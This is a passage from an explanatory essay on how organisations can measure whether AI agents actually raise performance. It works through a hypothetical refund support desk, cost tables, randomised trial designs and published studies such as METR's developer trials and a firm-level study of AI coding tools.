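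Suppose she doesn't know whether she has this agent or a worse one that catches 80% of fraud and flags 20% of honest claims. Each confirmed fraud multiplies the odds that she has the better agent by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while each false alarm halves them. It takes nearly six confirmed frauds to make up for one false alarm, and she sees two false alarms for every fraud. Her confidence falls until she relies on her own suspicions instead. She then investigates claims that she picked herself, sees that the agent judged them better than she did, and starts to trust it again. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when cases needing action are rare enough, a supervisor can go back and forth like this forever.

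When such cases are common, a supervisor can make the opposite mistake and become certain that a poor machine is better than she is. Most of the actions it recommends will turn out to be justified, and if she follows it, she never sees what it missed. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) concludes that people who keep overruling a machine don't necessarily distrust machines in general. They may just have seen the wrong cases.

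The model assumes that supervisors learn only from cases they act on. A desk can avoid this problem by also investigating a random sample of the claims the agent let through. This is harder in medicine, because doctors would not perform biopsies on randomly chosen healthy patients.

### Keeping more than one method

The engineers at Amazon Web Services tended to solve problems in similar ways once they all had the same suggestions. D'Antonio and Xie count this as a benefit because it makes the response to a fault more predictable. But if everyone handles a problem the same way, the records can't show whether another way would work better. When workers each dealt with refunds slightly differently, their manager might notice that one of them got fewer complaints.

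An agent can also make it easier to try different procedures. The desk could have the agent handle a random share of refunds in a new way, which is hard to arrange with people who have their own habits. Reviewers would need to check about 950 cases handled each way to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 6% to 3%, allowing for the errors they miss. At five minutes per check, this would cost about $6,300. If the new procedure reduced errors that much across all 6,000 cases, it would save $10,800 a week. Somebody still has to think of a new procedure, which gets harder when nobody on the desk has handled a refund for a year.

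## How to measure whether the organisation performs better

Comparing two random groups of refunds, each handled with a different procedure, can show which procedure causes fewer errors. It is harder to find out whether an organisation of people and agents performs better overall, because an agent changes costs, errors and people's work at the same time.

### What "better" has to specify

To check a claim that an agent made a firm "30% more productive", a reader needs to know the unit (a worker, a team or the whole company), the comparison (what would have happened without the agent), the outcomes (the results that count, including bad ones) and the period (how long those results have to last). For the support desk, a checkable claim would be that its weekly costs from July to December, including agent fees and the cost of errors, were lower than they would have been if workers had handled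 every case.

Choosing a comparison is the hardest part. Last year's figures are easy to find, but the desk may have had different products and refund rules then. The right comparison also depends on the decision. A manager considering dropping the agent needs to know how the desk would do without it now, with workers who may be out of practice. A manager at another desk considering buying it needs a comparison with workers who never had it. Neither comparison tests for complementarity, which would also require results for the agent alone.

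Firms often measure performance by speed because it is easy to count. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) defines software development productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent. By that definition, a team that finishes useless features faster hasn't become more productive.

### The support desk's account

The agent cuts the labour the desk needs from 1,667 hours a week to 1,250, including the time workers spend reading handovers and checking closed cases. Suppose the agent costs $5,000 a week and uncorrected errors rise from 500 to 600.

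| Per week | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $66,667 | $50,000 |
| Agent fees | $0 | $5,000 |
| Uncorrected errors | 500 | 600 |
| Total cost at $60 an error | $96,667 | $91,000 |
| Total cost at $150 an error | $141,667 | $145,000 |

The desk saves about $16,700 a week on labour. Overall, it is about $5,700 better off if an error costs $60 and about $3,300 worse off if an error costs $150, and it breaks even at about $117. A manager who left out the cost of errors and reported only labour and fees per correctly handled case would see a fall from $7.02 to $5.85, whatever an error costs.

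The labour saving is worth money only if the desk pays for fewer hours or uses the time for something valuable. If it keeps everyone and the spare hours produce nothing, it loses $11,000 a week, assuming each error costs $60. The practice scheme for beginners would cost about $2,450 a week, reducing the $5,700 gain to roughly $3,200.

An average cost per error can also hide a few very expensive errors. If 99 of the 100 extra errors cost $60 each and one costs $6,000, the whole gain disappears.

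The result depends on a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6%, which is hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, reviewers would have to check about 8,100 random cases from before the agent was introduced and another 8,100 from after. At five minutes per check, that would cost about $54,000, or nearly ten weeks of the gain. A desk that checks only 200 cases can rule out a very large rise in errors, but it can't determine whether the agent saves more money than it costs.

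### From the agent's score to the firm's profit

An agent's higher score may not raise the firm's profit, because the gain can be lost at several steps in between.

| Step | Apparent gain | Why it may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to worker | The agent passes more tests | Workers spend the time saved on checking and rework |
| Worker to team | Each engineer writes more code | The code waits for a reviewer |
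| Team to firm | The team finishes more projects | Customers don't pay for them, or competitors make the same gain and prices fall |

The first step can fail even with the best agents. Hong found that the models that led Epoch AI's capability index still fell short of its standard for an employee. The second step can fail if reviewers can't keep up. Suppose a team writes 100 code changes a week and its reviewers can handle 110. If agents raise the number written to 130, the team can release only 110, so releases rise by 10% rather than 30%. If the new changes also take reviewers 10% longer to read, the reviewers can handle only 100, so the team releases no more than before and 30 more changes join the queue every week.

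Real firms show signs of this bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. It used records of coding, project tracking and meetings at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

| Change after adoption | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
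| Code changes submitted for review | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

For agents, the estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become bigger, which a count of finished tasks would miss. They used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average didn't change. They found no significant change in employment either.

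Their method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. They argue that the date of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. That is plausible, though a firm expecting a busy year might hurry these steps. The data end in March 2026, before the latest agents arrived, and firms may have sped up their reviews since then.

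### Why people overestimate the gain

People also overstate gains because AI changes which tasks they do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an example. In an eight-hour day, an engineer writes four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends half the day on code, so now writes eight changes. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, a gain of 50%. METR also shows that, if people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two.

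The gap widens when AI makes one task much faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, METR's three figures are 67% for the old work, 124% for value and 200% for the new work. Some of the new work may be what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. An engineer might spend an hour building an elaborate dashboard that would once have taken a week, and count the whole week as time saved, although nobody needed the dashboard.

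METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of their work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Even these lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

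Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what more code means for research. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the research output.

Kwa settled on a multiplier of about 2.5 after allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. The company's overall progress would rise less, because it also depends on computing power. He cites an estimate that 2.8 times the output per researcher would mean about 1.8 times the progress.

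Kwa's weakest assumption is that all the extra code is useful. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold rise in code is equivalent to a fourfold rise, and research output only doubles. Kwa also assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most useful, though he admits that some may write code because it has become fun. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Still, the calculation shows why we shouldn't expect an eightfold rise in code to produce an eightfold rise in results.

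### Ways to make the comparison

An organisation can find out what would have happened without the agent by making it available for some people, cases or weeks but not others.

| What the desk varies | Main advantage | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Which workers have the agent | Shows how it affects their other cases | Workers share a queue and give each other advice |
| Which teams have it | Keeps most spillovers within a team | There are few teams to compare |
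| Which customers it serves | Provides many cases quickly | The same workers handle both groups |
| When each team gets it | Everyone gets it in the end | The agent and the work change during the rollout |
| Which weeks it is switched on | Compares each team with itself | Habits and unfinished cases carry over |

Spillovers can hide a benefit or a harm. If half the desk's workers have the agent but all of them take cases from one queue, the agent shortens the queue for everybody. Comparing the two groups' waiting times will then show no difference. In the Alibaba experiment, Wang and colleagues could detect a benefit to chats the agent never touched because they compared workers and also measured those chats.

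Comparing whole teams avoids much of this problem but wastes information. Cases in the same team resemble each other, since they share a manager and a way of working. If a team handles m cases and a share ρ of the variation in results lies between teams, the number of cases is worth only as much as

total cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten teams, 1,000 cases each and a ρ of only 1%, the desk's 10,000 cases are worth about 910. More cases from the same ten teams hardly help, so the desk would need more teams.

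If the desk randomises customers, it can collect results quickly but can't learn how the agent affects workers, because a worker who has become less attentive because of the agent will be less attentive with both groups of customers. Switching the agent off every other week has a similar weakness. The endoscopists in Poland may have paid less attention on the days without AI, and support workers might do the same in the weeks without the agent. The agent would then look better than it would in a comparison with workers who had never used it.

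Without randomisation, the desk can use difference-in-differences, the method from the farm example, to compare the change in its own results with the change at a similar desk that has no agent. If repeat contacts were rising faster at the first desk before the agent came, the method will wrongly attribute the faster rise to the agent.

Timing can make the results of any of these designs misleading. In the first few weeks, workers may try harder because the agent is new, or do badly because they are still learning to use it. Evaluators should report results week by week and continue the trial after the results settle. If the model is upgraded halfway through, the average result won't describe either version. The desk can keep the old version until the trial ends, or give the upgrade to half of the teams, chosen at random.

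An outside event sometimes makes it possible to compare work with and without a particular AI model. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers went back to an older model. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the rate at which developers got code accepted barely changed. An AI-generated summary is weak evidence, and some of the code accepted during those weeks may have been written earlier with Fable 5. Still, the reported result fits the idea that something other than the model was limiting output.

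### METR's developer trials

METR ran the trial mentioned earlier, in which developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%) but believed it had made them about 20% faster. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in early 2025, in open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

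The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects so well that they needed less help than most programmers.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who had taken part before (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new recruits (interval: 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) said in February that it didn't trust either result.

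Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's study. METR attributes this mainly to their higher expectations of AI, although it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent in the background while working on something else, so nobody could tell how long either task had taken.

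Suppose, for example, that AI saves 50% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 5% on the other half, for an average of 27.5%. If the developer keeps two-thirds of the tasks in the first half out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of about 16%. METR similarly thinks its own estimates are probably too low.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated how large the correction for selection might be. The overall speed-up in the data was about 6%, and it rose to about 20% after adjustments for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustments were deliberately chosen to favour large gains, so the 20% figure shows how much selection could have hidden and is not a best guess of the speed-up.

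METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People using Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

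Because everyone has the same task, people can't hold back tasks that suit AI. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how either compares with no AI. Its task also had one clear score and no colleagues to wait for, so a firm shouldn't expect its projects to finish 1.8 times as fast.

### One person with an agent, or two people

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) reports an experiment in which whether AI agents improved performance depends on whether one measures it per worker or per team. In October 2024, 2,234 people in the US wrote online adverts for a think tank. They were randomly paired with either a human partner or an AI agent that ran on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate pictures. Each team had 40 minutes to produce as many adverts as it could, with prizes for both quantity and quality.

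People working with an agent submitted 50% more adverts per worker than people in human pairs, but a pair has two workers, so the pairs submitted about a third more per team. A firm that wants to save on labour would therefore prefer the agent, though it would prefer the second person if it needed as many adverts as possible from one team by the end of the day.

Part of the 50% may also come from the task's rules. In human pairs, both people had to confirm each advert before submitting it, while a person with an agent could submit alone. Ju and Aral had no group of people working by themselves, so they can't say how many adverts a person would have produced without a partner.

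Other people then rated the adverts on seven-point scales. Working with the agent raised the score for text by 0.33 points and lowered the score for pictures by 0.13. It also made the adverts more alike. Delegating more work to the agent was correlated with better text but not with better pictures.

Ju and Aral tested whether this mattered to real readers by running about 2,000 of the adverts on the social network X, which showed them 4.9 million times. Adverts from the two kinds of team had similar click rates and costs per click. The analysis adjusts for the ratings of text and pictures, so it leaves out any effect the type of team had through those ratings. But the ratings differed too little for that effect to change the conclusion. The better text would add only about 0.002 percentage points to a click rate of roughly 0.15%.

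The test on X therefore provides no evidence that the agent made a typical advert more effective. The test used only one or two adverts from each team, so the extra adverts may still have been useful. A firm that tests many adverts and keeps the best might gain from having more to choose from, though it would gain less if they were all similar. Newer agents are likely to do better with pictures than GPT-4o did.

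### What firms report

Productivity gains tend to be smaller in studies that more closely resemble ordinary business. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of about 20% to 60% in controlled trials. Gains were generally smaller in natural experiments than in field experiments, and the economic effects they report for Denmark were below 1%.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty per cent of those who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%. About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and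 called its effect significant.

These answers are opinions rather than figures from company accounts. Respondents can feel faster without measuring anything, and few people can say what their company's profit would have been without AI. More than four in ten of those who described their own use were top executives, who may know the accounts better than the daily work. The 37% is also only the share of firms that see an effect, so the average size of the effect could have grown while that share stayed flat.

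The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 executives. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* reports that 12% of them said AI had both raised revenue and cut costs, while 56% said they were getting nothing from it.

Published accounts don't depend on opinion, but they may not show the effect of even a successful agent. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the view that profit margins and earnings forecasts in the S&P 500 showed no evidence of an effect from AI outside the seven big technology companies. The support desk's gain of $5,700 a week is about $295,000 a year, or 3% of operating profit in a firm that makes $10 million. An ordinary change in sales or exchange rates could easily hide a gain of that size. Profits can also stay flat when productivity rises, if competitors buy the same agent and customers get the benefit as lower prices.

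Outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind the most detailed assessment of one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

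METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. An AI developer can also turn faster coding into output more directly than most firms can, so the assessment's result is a poor guide for a bank or a retailer.

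### The productivity J-curve

Supporters of AI explain weak results so far with an argument from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson that a major new technology requires firms to redesign work and train people. The accounts include this spending at once but hardly include what it builds, such as better procedures. Measured productivity therefore dips before it rises, forming a J shape on a graph.

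The support desk could go through such a dip. Suppose it spends $15,000 a week for the first 13 weeks on writing instructions, changing its software and training workers. Even if the agent brings in the full gain of $5,700 a week from the first day, the desk loses $9,300 a week in its first quarter. It recovers the whole cost after about 34 weeks, so a manager who judged the agent after three months would cancel a good investment.

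In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the upward part of the curve had become visible in the US. Fortune reports that revised figures cut job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy was estimated to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. More output with few extra workers means higher productivity. But these figures don't show that AI was the cause, since firms that had hired too many people earlier could also produce more without hiring.

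The J-curve argument can excuse any disappointing result, because a fall in productivity can be explained as investment and a rise as the payoff. To make the argument useful, we have to specify which firms should improve and by when. Firms that spent heavily on redesigning work should at first do worse than similar firms that only bought agents, and later do better. If they had not overtaken those firms after, say, three years, the argument would be wrong for this technology. It would also be doubtful if firms with poor results had spent little on redesign, because they would have no hidden investment to explain the dip.

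McKinsey's survey offers some support. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who reported large profits from AI said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Only 92 respondents reported such profits, though, and successful firms can more easily afford a redesign. Chen and Stratton's results suggest another explanation, that output stays flat because nobody has dealt with the queue for review. Waiting would not fix that, but moving engineers from writing code to reviewing it might.

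### A measurement plan

A support desk can't wait for economists to settle whether AI agents improve performance, and it has better data about itself than they do. It should start recording its results at least two months before it introduces the agent, because nobody can reconstruct them properly afterwards.

| What to measure | How | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time from the customer's first message to the final solution | Time per chat can fall while customers need more chats |
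| Final resolution | Check random closed cases | The agent may count a case as resolved when the customer gives up |
| Severe errors | Count them separately and check every high-value case | A random sample contains very few |
| Recontact | Share of customers who return with the same problem within seven days | Some unhappy customers never return |
| Worker strain | Anonymous surveys, overtime and resignations | Managers may not notice it |
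| Unaided skill | Withdrawal tests | The work may have become harder since the last test |
| Error detection | Seeded errors | Reviewers may learn to recognise them |

Recontact is easy to measure because the logs cover every case, but small changes are hard to detect when the rate is high. At Alibaba, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same problem. At that rate, the desk would need about 38,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. If it split its 10,000 weekly cases evenly, collecting them would take nearly eight weeks.

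Random checks are not enough to catch severe errors. If reviewers check 3,000 random cases and find no severe error, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, as long as they would have recognised one. There could still be up to six a week among the 6,000 cases the agent closes. The desk should therefore also check every refund above a set amount and trace each serious complaint back to the decision that caused it.

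Workers have to answer the questions about strain themselves. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 47% of middle managers and ordinary staff who used AI reported at least one bad effect, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. Rising strain may also be an early sign of costs that the weekly account doesn't yet include, since experienced workers who resign are expensive to replace.

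After the rollout, the desk could keep sending a random 5% of cases to workers without the agent. If the agent saves $5,700 a week overall, this would cost about $280 a week, provided the agent's fees fall with the number of cases. In a year the desk would collect 26,000 cases for comparison. If about a fifth of customers normally come back, that would give it an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-percentage-point difference in recontact. These cases would also give workers some practice and keep the comparison up to date when the refund rules or the model change. The desk would still need its figures from before the rollout, because these cases can't show how it would have done with workers who never had an agent.

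The desk should add up the costs but also report the seven results separately, because a single score could let a gain in speed cancel out a loss of skill that won't matter until an outage next year. The desk should also decide before the trial which results would make it restrict the agent, because almost any set of seven results will include a good one. For example, it might decide that if severe errors double on orders that arrive in several parcels, workers will take over those orders from the agent, even if the agent still saves money overall.
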